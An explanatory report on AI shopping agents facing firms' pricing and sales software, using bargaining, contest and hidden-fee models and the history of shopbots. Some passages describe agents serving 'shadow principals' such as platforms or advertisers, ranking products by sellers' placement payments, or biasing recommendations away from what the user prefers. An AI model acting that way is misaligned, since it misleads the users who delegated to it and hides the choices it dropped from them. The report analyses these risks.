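# Arms races between consumers' AI agents and companies' AI agents

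## What personal agents and company agents do, and what coming out ahead means

A personal AI agent, or consumer-side agent, is software that searches for products, compares them, negotiates or buys for a consumer. Companies run their own AI software, called firm-side agents, to set prices, write listings, answer buyers' questions and sometimes bargain. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) uses the term "agentic markets" for markets in which both consumers and firms delegate search, interaction and even payment to such software. A third party is usually involved too. This is the agent provider, the company that builds and runs the consumer's agent and may have interests of its own. When both sides automate, the gain could go to the consumer, the firm or the agent provider.

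### One purchase from both sides

Suppose a woman asks Muse, the agent Meta launched in September 2026, to buy her a coffee machine. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on a dedicated cloud computer with its own browser, where it can open shops' pages, fill in forms and negotiate. A separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks for her consent before it buys. Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Link directly. For the rest, according to Stripe, the wallet issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase.

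How much of the decision the woman has handed over depends on whether she gets back a shortlist or a single product. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) distinguishes an assistant, which gives the consumer a shortlist to evaluate, from an agent, which picks the product itself. Consent before payment gives her a veto in either case, but only over the products that reach her. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, point out that a shopper who uses an agent never sees the products it dropped and cannot tell whether it ranked products by quality or by what sellers paid for placement.

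Companies have also automated their side of the sale, and their prices may come from a specialist's software. In the last months of the Biden administration, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, examined eight pricing consultants. Its former chief technologist Stephanie Nguyen told The American Prospect (2025) that they were working with more than 250 clients. Their services included setting prices for individuals, sorting customers by profile, and ranking tools that change which products people see. Companies can also use software to answer questions from shoppers or their agents. Microsoft's *Conversations that convert* advertises "Brand Agents" that guide customers on a merchant's own site in the brand's voice. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart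 and others on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for direct dealings between personal agents and company agents.

Retailers also decide which agents to admit, and their policies differ. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that QVC lets agents complete purchases, and that the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own, a policy now before the US courts. Walmart compromises by having its own agent, Sparky, take over the basket when a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini.

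At the end of 2026, the main general-purpose agents that consumers can use for shopping are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Osmonbekov reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse within about six weeks of its launch, and that shopping was its most common use. Weekly use was lower. Some weeks after the launch, just over three million people gave it at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Dots work inside ChatGPT, and browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Each one gets its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI introduced Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened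 them to the $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. It also names a smaller rival, the startup Instinct. Some shops have their own agents, such as Sparky and Amazon's Rufus.

### Splitting a gain of 40

Suppose the coffee machine is worth 100 to the woman and costs the seller 60. These are their reservation prices, the most she would pay and the least the seller would accept. Any price between them leaves both better off. The total gain from the trade is 40 whatever the price, and the price determines how they divide it. At a price of 75, the woman gains 25, which is the consumer surplus, and the seller gains 15, which is the producer surplus.

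If each side pays 2 for an equally good agent and the price stays at 75, the woman's gain falls to 23 and the seller's to 13. The other 4 goes to whoever supplies the agents, partly to cover computing and perhaps partly as profit.

It may seem odd that anyone would pay for this. The reason appears once the price responds to who is armed. Assume that an agent facing an unassisted opponent moves the price by 5 in its principal's favour:

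| | Seller has no agent | Seller has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer has no agent** | Price 75: buyer 25, seller 15 | Price 80: buyer 20, seller 18 |
| **Buyer has an agent** | Price 70: buyer 28, seller 10 | Price 75: buyer 23, seller 13 |

The woman does better with an agent whether the seller has one (23 against 20) or not (28 against 25). The seller also does better with an agent whether she has one (13 against 10) or not (18 against 15). So both buy agents, and both end up worse off than if neither had. In an arms race like this, rivals spend money on tools whose effects largely cancel out, so each pays more for about the same position. The economist Allison Schrager means this when she calls shopping "a technology arms race" in which consumers have little choice but to use agents (Schrager (2026), in *AI is bringing haggling back to holiday shopping*).

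Equal agents are a special case. After both sides pay their fees, the woman does better than her original 25 only if the price drops below 73, and the seller does better than the original 15 only if it rises above 77. Between those prices, both are worse off than before. At 70, the woman comes out ahead with 28, while the seller gets 8. At 80, each side nets 18, which is 3 more than the seller had before and 7 less than the woman had.

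Making the agent free to the consumer need not change any of this. Muse costs most users nothing, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when it helps them complete a sale. In the example, the seller would then pay a fee of 4 and the woman would pay none. If the seller passes half the fee on, the price rises to 77, which includes her share without showing it as a separate charge. Her gain is 23 and the seller's is 13, the same as when each paid 2.

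An agent can also enlarge the 40, which the table leaves out. It might find a machine that suits the woman better and is worth 110 to her, save her an evening of reading reviews, or complete a purchase she would have abandoned. These gains do not come at the seller's expense, and no rival tool cancels them. Meta's launch statement lists selling a car for more, lowering a bill and adjusting a training plan as things Muse gets done. The user's gain is someone else's loss in the first two examples, but not in the third.

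With more than one buyer, the seller can practise price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices for the same thing according to what the seller thinks each will pay. Suppose a second customer values the machine at 70. At a single price of 75, he doesn't buy it. A seller who could tell how much each buyer would pay might charge the woman 95 and him 68. His gain would then rise from 0 to 2, hers would fall from 25 to 5, and the seller's would rise from 15 to 43. Total gains would rise from 40 to 50, while the consumers' combined gain would fall from 25 to 7.

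Both sides of a long dispute over charging buyers different prices can cite those numbers. Schrager gives the usual economist's defence, that varied prices let more people take part in a market, and cites airlines, which lowered basic fares once they could charge separately for seats and bags. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who once worked on travel pricing, focuses on consumers' shrinking surplus. A seller can get the same effect without varying the price of any one product, by changing the order in which products appear. In *AI will rip off consumers unless they fight back*, O'Neil recalls searching Amazon for a beanbag chair at the same moment as a friend. Roughly the same product topped both pages, at $188 on hers and $88 on her friend's. This is one anecdote about two similar listings, and the cause could be innocent, but it shows why a seller's guess about a buyer's reservation price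 is worth money, and why the other side would want to learn what an agent knows about its principal's budget.

### Three meanings of "ahead"

In the earlier case where both sides have agents and the price is 75, the woman nets 23 and the seller 13, so she gets the larger share. People in a negotiation tend to compare shares this way, but the comparison is little help in judging whether automation benefited her. She already had the larger share before anyone bought an agent, and it was worth more than 23.

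A better test is whether she does better than she would without an agent, but "without an agent" can mean two things. If she alone gave up her agent, the seller's agent would push the price to 80 and she would keep 20, so her agent earns her 3. If neither side had ever automated, she would have 25, so automation on both sides has cost her 2. A provider can truthfully advertise the gain of 3, but the comparison with 25 is the one that shows whether consumers as a group have gained.

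She may also want to know how she fares against other consumers. Suppose a neighbour uses a weaker agent, pays 80 and keeps 20. She is ahead of him by 3, even though she is worse off than she was before. Unequal agents are already on sale. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists plans at $20 and $100 a month above Muse's free tier. The more expensive plan may or may not get its users lower prices. If it does, sellers could charge the neighbour more to recover what they can no longer get from her.

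*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) measures several of these quantities separately in a simulation. Language models played two hundred car renters and six rental firms, whose contracts carried a daily rate, a refuelling charge and a pre-ticked add-on that an assistant could cancel online. Half the renters received assistants. When sellers' behaviour was held fixed, assistants that could act for the renter cut spending by $13.70 per renter per day. When sellers could adapt, they raised their daily rates and the saving shrank to $8.70. Adopters were still better off than in a market with no assistants, but their saving was only about two-thirds of what it had been when sellers could not respond. About $3.70 of the $8.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid for taxis, which is the enlarged gain that the table above leaves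 out.

Renters without assistants lost an estimated $0.40 a day in the simulation, with a confidence interval from a saving of $0.60 to a loss of $1.30. Adopters therefore came out ahead of other renters without detectably hurting them. This was surprising because, in standard theory, customers who pay a hidden fee subsidise those who avoid it, so when half the market starts avoiding the fee, the rest should pay more. Using a version of the market without language models, Huang and Xiao had forecast a loss of $3.60 a day. However, the simulated renters were unusually careful. They read the fine print on four days in five, while field studies find that at most one shopper in a hundred opens a licence agreement.

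In the formal model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, some consumers lose even when the selling platform and consumers as a whole both gain.

### The hopeful view and the gloomy one

The optimistic view rests on a premise from Patrick Collison, Stripe's co-founder. According to *AI agents could shift market power towards consumers* (Neely, 2026), Collison described companies as the first superintelligence because they can put enormous resources into understanding and influencing customers, who have neither the time nor the information to respond. Hidden fees and awkward cancellation procedures are profitable because people are busy, but an agent can read every clause of a contract with little effort. If firms' advantage consists of time and information, cheap software that gives consumers both should erode it and leave firms to compete on the product. Collison has a stake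 in this turning out well, since Stripe handles Muse's payments.

MIT researchers make a similar case, which LaMontagne summarises in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*. They argue that limits of time, attention and expertise keep people from searching widely, and that agents could make it worth doing some tasks that people now skip, such as comparing insurance policies or negotiating a lease. Hopes for better-informed consumers predate AI agents. In 2015, Alex Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen wrote in Cato Unbound's *The End of Asymmetric Information* that buyer and seller very often had "roughly equal knowledge".

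O'Neil takes the pessimistic view, arguing that sellers can now combine surveillance with AI to find how much a particular buyer will pay, rather than relying on broad categories of customer. She does not discuss consumers' own agents. Schrager argues in a column that if one merchant charges more because of a buyer's expensive postcode, the buyer's agent can find another who charges less. But under the condition O'Neil sets, that one seller dominates or all sellers use similar technology, the agent has no cheaper merchant to find.

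Companies' greater scale would settle the matter if consumers had to build their own agents, but consumers can use agents built by large providers. Pessimists can point out that a retailer that sells 100,000 coffee machines and learns to get 1 more for each earns an extra 100,000 to spend on the next improvement, while a shopper who learns to pay 1 less saves only 1. They can conclude that the firm, with more resources, will always adapt faster. But a provider with ten million users can spread the cost of a better negotiator just as a retailer can, and learn from far more purchases than any one shopper makes.

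That moves the difficulty to the provider. The MIT researchers contrast a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user controls and takes from shop to shop, with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends out and has reason to tune to its own interests. Muse and Dots fit neither description neatly. They work across shops, but their makers also have business customers. Meta (2026) has started a division to help businesses use AI to grow, and OpenAI (2026) sells companies agents that answer their customers. Meta says that Muse keeps users' conversations from its advertising systems. Schrager concedes that an agent may not act in its user's best interests, but relies on competition to address this, since a dissatisfied shopper can switch to another agent. However, it is hard for her to notice that the agent served her badly when she has never seen the coffee machines it left out.

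## What economic models predict when both sides automate

The coffee-machine table was based on the assumption that an agent facing an unassisted opponent moves the price by 5. Economists can derive such figures from models, most of which are decades older than AI agents. The models give different predictions about who gains, mainly because they describe different situations. In some, two parties haggle over one price, while in others, shops post prices and buyers search, or sellers hide a fee where few buyers look.

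### What patience is worth in a negotiation

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of haggling in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain until one accepts the other's proposal. Each party values a gain less the longer it is delayed. For example, a buyer whose patience is 0.9 values 10 in the next round at 9 today.

Suppose the buyer proposes. The seller will accept any offer worth at least as much as refusing, which would let it propose in the next round. What the seller could claim then depends, by the same reasoning, on what the buyer could claim in the round after that. Solving the two conditions together gives the proposer a share of

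(1 − r) / (1 − pr),

where p is the proposer's patience and r the responder's. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, proves that this is the only possible division when neither side believes threats that the other would not carry out. The parties agree on the first offer.

If a seller has a patience of 0.99 and a buyer has a patience of 0.9, the buyer gets 9.2% of the gain when she proposes first and 8.3% when the seller does. On the coffee machine's gain of 40, that is between 3 and 4, so she pays more than 96. If an agent raises her patience to 0.99, her share rises to about half and the price falls to about 80. The price falls because she now loses less by waiting for another round of talks, not because she has learned anything new about the machine or the seller.

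There is some reason to expect agents to have this effect. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that people hurry to settle because their time is scarce, whereas an agent needs only computing power. An agent can start early, hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for longer. The chapter gives the example of an agent that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in summer 2027. An agent could do less for someone with an urgent purchase, such as replacing a coffee machine that broke that morning.

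The seller can also become more patient, and only relative patience matters. If the seller's agent raises the seller's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, the buyer's share drops back to 9%, even though the buyer still has an agent. Each side can keep reversing the other's gains in this way.

Most shops do not haggle. In *Modeling Bargaining*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) analyze bargaining in which only one side may make offers and delay is costly. That side captures the whole gain from trade, however impatient it is. A seller that posts a price and knows the buyer values a product at 100 therefore charges 100, and the patience of the buyer's agent does not lower the price. To pay less, the buyer needs a seller that will consider counter-offers, or a rival shop. A rival's offer helps only if it beats the price the buyer could bargain for. An offer of 85 helps a buyer who would otherwise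 pay 96, but not one who can already get 80.

The largest omission is private information. Rubinstein's bargainers settle at once because they know each other's reservation prices and patience. In practice, the seller does not know that the buyer would pay 100, and the buyer does not know that the machine cost 60. Each then has a reason to hold out and bluff about their limit, so talks can fail even though a deal would benefit both. Secrecy also matters more when the seller posts prices. If the seller learns the buyer's limit, a buyer who can make counter-offers may still get half the gains from the deal, but one who can only accept or reject a personalized price gets none.

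Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, judge AI negotiators against a theory that allows for private information. This lets them distinguish an agent that creates value from one that gives value to the other side, or destroys it by stalling or accepting a deal worse than no deal.

### Spending to win a larger share

Unlike Rubinstein's model, in which patience takes no effort, the Tullock contest covers the case where each side must spend effort to gain an advantage. Each side's share of a prize equals its effort divided by the total effort of both. In the version in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), each side's payoff is its share of the prize minus the cost of its own effort.

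When both sides have equal costs and make equal effort, 1% more effort raises a side's share of the prize by about a quarter of a percentage point, so each side adds effort until it is spending a quarter of the prize. If the buyer and the seller compete for the whole 40, each spends 10, receives 20 and keeps 10. They split the gain as evenly as they would have without spending anything, but half of it has gone on agents.

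This waste stays the same when AI gets cheaper. If the cost of effort halves for both sides, each buys twice as much and still spends 10. A smaller prize does reduce the waste. In the coffee-machine table, the price moved only between 70 and 80, so each side would spend 2.50 competing over that 10, close to the fee of 2 assumed there. Diminishing returns also reduce it. If a side has to quadruple its effort to double its weight in the formula, each spends an eighth of the prize rather than a quarter. Shahidi and colleagues expect returns to agent quality to diminish eventually, but they add that if performance depends on computing power, the price of an agent could rise with the stakes of the deal.

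If effort costs the firm half as much as it costs the buyer, the firm wins two thirds. Each side spends about 8.90 of the 40, but the firm's money buys twice the effort. The firm keeps 17.80 after costs and the buyer keeps 4.40. If the firm's costs are a tenth of the buyer's, the buyer keeps about 0.30, and total spending falls from 20 in the even contest to less than 7. A large capability gap therefore wastes less money but leaves the buyer with almost nothing. The buyer still competes. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) sets out the general solution, in which at least two contestants always stay active.

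*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) considers differences not only in cost but also in how much each contestant values the prize and how well it bargains. A firm values the prize more if it can use what it learns on later customers.

### Does scale favour the firm?

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, ask whether better bots will set off an arms race that favours those with more computing power, data and skill. The contest model makes this worry precise by predicting that a firm wins the larger share if its effort costs less per deal than the consumer's.

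But negotiating software may not cost a firm less per transaction than it costs a provider of consumer agents. Suppose a better program costs $10 million to develop. Spread over the first year, that is $10 per sale for a retailer with a million sales, but 5 cents per purchase for an agent provider whose ten million users each make twenty purchases. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent's pooled experience could also give the bargaining power of a frequent trader to someone who buys a home once a decade.

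Retailers can also get scale by renting software from specialists, such as the pricing consultants the Federal Trade Commission examined. A seller also knows its own costs and stock, which outsiders can't fully work out from purchases, however many they observe. So the firm's assumed two-to-one advantage could shrink, disappear or reverse, depending on the product, and a small shop facing Muse is probably the weaker party.

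The user's outcome depends on the provider's incentives as well as its costs, because the provider decides how hard to fight and fights for its own revenue. If the provider pays for all the effort and keeps half of whatever it wins for the user, it will compete as though the prize were half as large. The user's side then wins only a third of the prize, the same share as if its effort had cost twice as much. Of the 40, the user's side gets 13.30 and the user keeps 6.70, compared with the 10 she kept in the even contest after paying for everything herself.

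A provider's incentives also depend on how it charges. A provider on a flat subscription gains from a better price only if the customer notices and stays, and it pays for the computing used in each further round of negotiation. A provider that takes a percentage from the seller earns more when the price is higher. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which an agent chooses both the AI model and the amount of computing to spend on a user's task. Under a contract that pays in proportion to results, the agent's best choice of model switches at a particular rate of pay. The calibration used mathematics and exam questions, so it provides little evidence about the rates that shopping would require. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may serve alongside its user's.

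### Hidden fees and the consumers who avoid them

A 2006 model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson gives a reason to doubt that consumers' agents will easily gain an advantage by reading the small print. The model deals with "shrouded attributes", which are costs that some buyers overlook, such as printer ink or a hotel minibar.

Suppose competing shops sell the coffee machine, which costs them 60, with a pre-ticked warranty at 20 that costs them nothing and is worth nothing. Competition removes their profit, so they cut the advertised price by whatever they expect to earn on warranties. An agent unticks the box:

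| Buyers with an agent | Advertised price, paid by those with an agent | Total paid by those without |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 40 | 60 |
| Half | 50 | 70 |
| Nine in ten | 58 | 78 |
| All | 60 | – |

The average payment is 60 in every row. The first users save 20, but other consumers fund those savings as adoption spreads, and sellers lose nothing. Each buyer has a strong reason to get an agent, but once everyone has one, each buyer pays 60 again, plus the cost of the agent. This arms race is among consumers and involves no firm-side agent.

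An honest shop cannot easily break the pattern. If half the buyers have agents and the shop charges 60 with no warranty, it looks more expensive than rivals that charge 50. If it explains the trick to a customer, she can go to a rival, untick the warranty box and pay 50.

The result weakens where sellers have market power, because they keep part of the fee revenue as profit and lose it when an agent avoids the fee. Huang and Xiao also object that the theory lets sellers respond only through prices, when real sellers also decide how openly to disclose a fee and how difficult to make cancelling. In their car-rental simulation, some sellers dropped fees altogether, which spared customers without assistants too. That helps explain why the simulated burden on those customers was so much smaller than forecast.

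### The comparison service's cut

Even when comparison lowers prices, shoppers may not benefit. In 2001 the economists Michael Baye and John Morgan modelled an "information gatekeeper", a website that compares prices and charges for access.

Suppose two towns each have one shop, which pays 60 for a machine, and one buyer, who values it at 100. If buyers can't compare prices, each shop charges 100 and the shops keep the entire gain of 80. A website that listed both prices for free would push the price down to 60, and the buyers would get the 80. If the website's owner charges shops for each listing, each shop lists only some of the time, because competition would keep them from recovering the fee if both always listed. Buyers check the site first and buy locally if it lists nothing. The owner earns most by charging 20 per listing. Each shop then lists half the time, at prices between 80 and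 100. On average, the shops keep 40 of the 80, the owner gets 20 and the buyers get 20.

Buyers do better than before the website existed but far worse than they would if shops could list for free, even though buyers pay nothing to use it. The owner profits by limiting competition between shops. In Baye and Morgan's general result, too, the gatekeeper makes access cheap enough for every consumer to join but charges sellers more than would be best for society, and prices continue to differ between shops.

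An agent provider could occupy this position. Muse resembles it, since it is free to most users and has a planned charge for businesses. There are two important differences. An agent that browses the open web can read a shop's price whether or not the shop has paid, unless the shop blocks it. And if shoppers use several agents, a shop can refuse to deal with the most expensive one. A provider whose users rely on it alone has much more power over sellers, because sellers have no other way to reach those users.

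### Models written for AI buyers

Recent theoretical work extends these older ideas to cases where software searches or chooses. *The Coasean Singularity?* is the broadest of these works and has no formal model of its own. It assumes that agents greatly reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and contracting, and uses existing economics to trace the consequences. One of its five authors works for Amazon.

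Shahidi and colleagues see the clearest gains for consumers where firms profit from consumers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract after misjudging how much they will use their phones. Consumers may lose where products differ. If an agent finds the machine that best suits a buyer, the alternatives become less attractive to her, so the seller can charge more. A machine worth 110 to her may therefore cost more than one worth 100. Agents that reveal their users' preferences also make it easier for sellers to set personalized prices, though agents may withhold information to get a better deal. Sellers may respond by making their offers harder to compare, as online retailers did when price-comparison sites arrived.

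The chapter also notes that many economists expected the internet to make prices converge, which largely did not happen. One explanation it gives is that shoppers' time became more valuable as they became more productive, which offset the time the internet saved them. If that is right, agents could make prices converge where websites did not, because their searches use little of the shopper's time. Other shoppers may benefit too. In the model in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, inspections and purchases generate feedback that later consumers learn from.

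Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, focus on the instructions people give their agents. They propose a two-stage "preference selection game" in which people choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. The game builds on Thomas Schelling's insight that you can get a better deal by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for one than you are. Human negotiators bring their own preferences, but an owner can in principle set an AI agent's preferences freely. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gain from trade, but they do not solve the game.

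Suppose a consumer and a seller have a gain of 40 to split if they make a deal, and each tells its agent to be soft or tough. Two soft agents take 20 each, a tough agent takes 25 from a soft one and leaves it 15, and two tough agents reach no deal. Each side does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. If neither can see the other's choice, in the symmetric equilibrium each is tough a quarter of the time, and about 6% of deals fail. If a tough agent instead takes 35 and leaves 5, each side is tough three quarters of the time, more than half of deals fail, and the average gain per side falls from 18.75 to 8.75. A consumer comes out ahead if she can commit to being tough first and prove it to the seller. Sellers already do something similar when they post a fixed price.

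The two sides may be able to avoid an arms race because software can be inspected. Hadfield and Koh cite work on agents that read each other's source code before acting. Such agents can cooperate even in a single encounter where self-interest would normally prevent it. For this to work, a shop and an agent provider would have to show each other their code.

Economic models also describe cases in which an agent helps consumers as a group by departing from its user's immediate preferences. In a model by Ichihashi and Smolin (2023), an AI biases its recommendations to lower a monopolist's price. An agent that never recommended a coffee machine priced above 80 would sometimes keep its user from making a worthwhile purchase, but if enough agents did the same, the seller would have to charge 80.

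*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* has the most complete model of how prices respond. Three firms each sell one product, of high, middle or low quality. A platform hosts two of the products, and shoppers without AI see only those two. When comparing them, these shoppers give too little weight to whichever of price and quality stands out less. An AI agent can choose from all three products and has exact information about how much each shopper cares about quality. It either gives the shopper its two best matches to compare or picks one product for her to approve.

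When the AI picks the product, consumers can lose because their earlier mistake was keeping prices down. In the model, shoppers without AI pay too much attention to price, so firms cannot charge fully for quality until an agent weighs it correctly. Suppose three products have qualities of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, a platform hosts the best two, and shoppers would pay between 0 and 200 per unit of quality. If shoppers give quality half its proper weight, the model's formulas give prices of 59 and 18 without AI. With an agent, these rise to 115 and 30, and total consumer surplus falls by about a fifth. If shoppers already weigh quality correctly, the prices without AI are 118 and 35. The agent then lowers both prices because it brings in the third product, and consumer surplus rises by about 2%.

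A shortlist can raise prices. The middle product may appear beside the best one for some shoppers and beside the cheapest for others, but its maker can charge only one price. The maker sometimes earns more by keeping that price high and losing the thriftier shoppers, which lets the maker of the best product raise its price too. Shoppers can also choose badly from a good shortlist. Someone who used to buy the best product may see it next to the middle one, focus on the price difference and switch, losing more in quality than she saves. This can happen even when the best product has become cheaper and the AI has ranked it first.

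The effect on consumers also depends on which products the platform hosted before. If it hosted the best and the worst, a shortlist raises total consumer surplus wherever the model has a stable solution, and an agent that picks the product raises it if the newly available middle product is good enough. If it hosted the best two, an agent that picks helps consumers only when the middle product is close in quality to the cheap newcomer. The design that earns the platform the most can leave consumers better or worse off than before.

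These losses arise even though the model's AI is loyal and sellers charge everyone the same price. The model also has no firm-side agents other than sellers who set profit-maximizing prices. Adding steering, price discrimination or other firm-side agents could leave consumers worse off, or better off if agents that know the shopper this well used that knowledge to bargain.

### What theory cannot settle

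How much the contest wastes depends on the size of the prize, which has to be measured. A contest over the whole gain from trade wastes half of it, while a contest over a few per cent of the price hardly matters. Economists have measured both the prize and its cost for the speed race in financial trading, but doing the same for shopping would require data on what agents cost and how far they move prices. Stocker and Lehr think the outcomes depend too much on the particular market to forecast reliably, and they call for systems to measure them.

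Theory also cannot establish whether shops will negotiate. If they keep posting prices, a consumer's agent will gain little from patience and much more from finding rival sellers. If personal offers replace posted prices, bargaining skill and secrecy become more valuable. Sellers will have much of the influence over which form of sale prevails, but the models mostly take that form as given.

Most of these models also compare settled outcomes and leave out the time it takes to reach them. An agent that finds a new way to save money benefits its users until sellers adjust. If agents improve faster than sellers respond, users could keep benefiting for years even where theory predicts no lasting gain. Only experiments and market data can show how quickly sellers respond. Researchers can also test whether AI buyers choose as the models assume. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) places an AI buyer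 in a simulated duopoly and presents economically equivalent fees in different ways.

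## Price-comparison bots and pricing software in online retail since 1995

Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder, the first price-comparison bot for online shoppers, in the summer of 1995. A user typed in a CD's title and artist, and the program fetched the price from several online CD shops, as Crowston and MacInnes describe in *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices*. Several shops blocked the program from fetching their prices.

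By 1999 these programs, known as shopbots, covered much more than CDs. Greenwald and Kephart's *Shopbots and Pricebots* describes one that was billed as comparing a million prices on 100,000 computer products. Retailers had also become less likely to block shopbots. Amazon and Barnes & Noble tolerated queries from a book-comparison service, reasoning that buyers cared about a shop's brand as well as its price.

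Shopbots saved shoppers a little money. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) gives the example of buying a Harry Potter book. Spending five minutes checking three large booksellers' websites saved a penny. A shopbot took 20 seconds to list about fifty combinations of shop and delivery option, and the cheapest was 50 cents less than the best price from the three booksellers.

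### Shutting the bots out

The largest dispute over access concerned auctions. Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, let buyers search more than a hundred auction sites at once, but about 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. eBay was willing to license searches made at a user's request, but Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings continuously, which made its searches faster and let it alert users when an auction changed. After the talks failed, eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by sending its requests through other organizations' servers. BargainFinder, by contrast, had checked each site's instructions to robots and stopped if asked.

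In May 2000 the United States District Court for the Northern District of California, in *eBay, Inc. vs. Bidder's Edge, Inc* (2000), ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated programs to copy eBay's auction database without eBay's permission. The legal ground was trespass to chattels, or interference with someone else's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. Bidder's Edge made about 100,000 requests a day, but even on eBay's figures these were at most 1.53% of the total, and eBay identified no specific extra cost. The judge was more concerned that if he allowed the copying, other aggregators would do the same and together they would slow or crash the site. He said the court was poorly suited to decide how to balance open information and property rights for the public's benefit, and he did not weigh the allegation that eBay was acting anticompetitively.

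Bidder's Edge could still collect listings by hand, but this was impractical for a company tracking five million items. It closed the following year. In 2003 California's Supreme Court limited the trespass doctrine to cases where the computer system suffers some harm. Whether a shop may turn away a buyer's software is still in dispute, most prominently in Amazon v. Perplexity. Losing one dominant seller can matter more to a comparison tool than any pricing tactic. Bidder's Edge expected to lose a third of its users without eBay.

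### Haggling agents at MIT

Kasbah, built at the MIT Media Lab, negotiated prices, whereas BargainFinder only compared them. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* (Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues) reports a six-hour trial of the system in October 1996 with 171 people attending a symposium. Each participant received three objects and 50 units of play money, and could buy a bottle of wine for 70 units at the end of the day. To trade, people told an agent what to buy or sell, what price to start from, the worst price to accept, and how quickly to move between the two. An "anxious" agent changed its price at a steady rate, while a "frugal" buyer stayed near its first offer until late in the day.

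Participants created 625 agents, of which 510 made deals. As the bargaining models would suggest, anxious buyers paid more than frugal ones for virtually every type of good. For mugs, they paid about 45 on average, compared with 25 for frugal buyers. Only 65% of frugal agents got a mug, compared with 90% of anxious ones, but for most other goods frugal agents closed deals more often. One explanation is that people kept intervening. They changed or deleted their agents' instructions 6.5 times on average, so the results reflect human bargaining as well as the software's.

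Kasbah also provides little evidence about a capability gap, because buyers and sellers used the same simple code. Chavez and colleagues had simplified the agents after early tests suggested that people were uneasy about letting software they could not predict make a purchase for them. They concluded that users' trust would limit such agents more than AI technology would. Users had some grounds for caution, because agents bargained without taking into account what their owner's other agents had spent, and some participants ended up committed to more purchases than they could afford.

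*Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998) describes a follow-up marketplace at the university, but negotiation did not spread to ordinary shopping. Kephart and colleagues observed in 2000 that most online retailers posted take-it-or-leave-it prices. The better evidence on how sellers respond to shoppers' software therefore comes from price comparison.

### What sellers did on Pricewatch

Pricewatch was a comparison site for computer parts that ranked offers from cheapest to most expensive. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) uses hourly records of its memory module prices from May 2000 to May 2001, along with sales and wholesale cost data from a retailer that ran two of the listed websites. Each website sold low-, medium- and high-quality modules, and used the low-quality modules to compete for a place on the list.

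Shoppers responded to tiny price differences. For one common low-quality module, the price elasticity of demand was −24.9, meaning a 1% price cut would raise sales by roughly 25%. Most of this response came from the change in a website's position on the list. Falling from first place to seventh cut a website's sales of the module by 83%, even though the cheapest offer averaged $63 and the twelfth-cheapest averaged less than $7 more.

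Under a standard pricing rule, a seller's markup equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, so customers this price-sensitive should have held markups to 3–6%. But the retailer's markups on memory modules averaged about 12%. Ellison and Ellison attribute the difference to obfuscation.

The crudest method was to move the price into the shipping fee, which Pricewatch at first left out of its rankings. It became fairly common for shops to list a module at $1 and add $40 for "shipping and handling" at the checkout. Pricewatch then required every shop to offer ground shipping for no more than $11. One shop responded by giving those orders low priority and warning that they might take two weeks to arrive. Eventually Pricewatch ranked offers by the total including shipping, which seemed to work, but only for customers who wanted the slowest delivery. Another shop charged $15.91 extra for three-day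 delivery, which cost it about $4 more to provide.

Sellers also made the listed product worse. The cheapest modules often came with no warranty and a 20% fee for returns. Many were of poor quality, even though a better module sometimes cost only a dollar or two more wholesale. The top listings for processors left out the fan, which an experienced installer can attach in under a minute, but a novice might break a $200 chip trying. A shop that advertised a decent product on fair terms would have appeared below dozens of cheaper offers, so most shops copied the practice.

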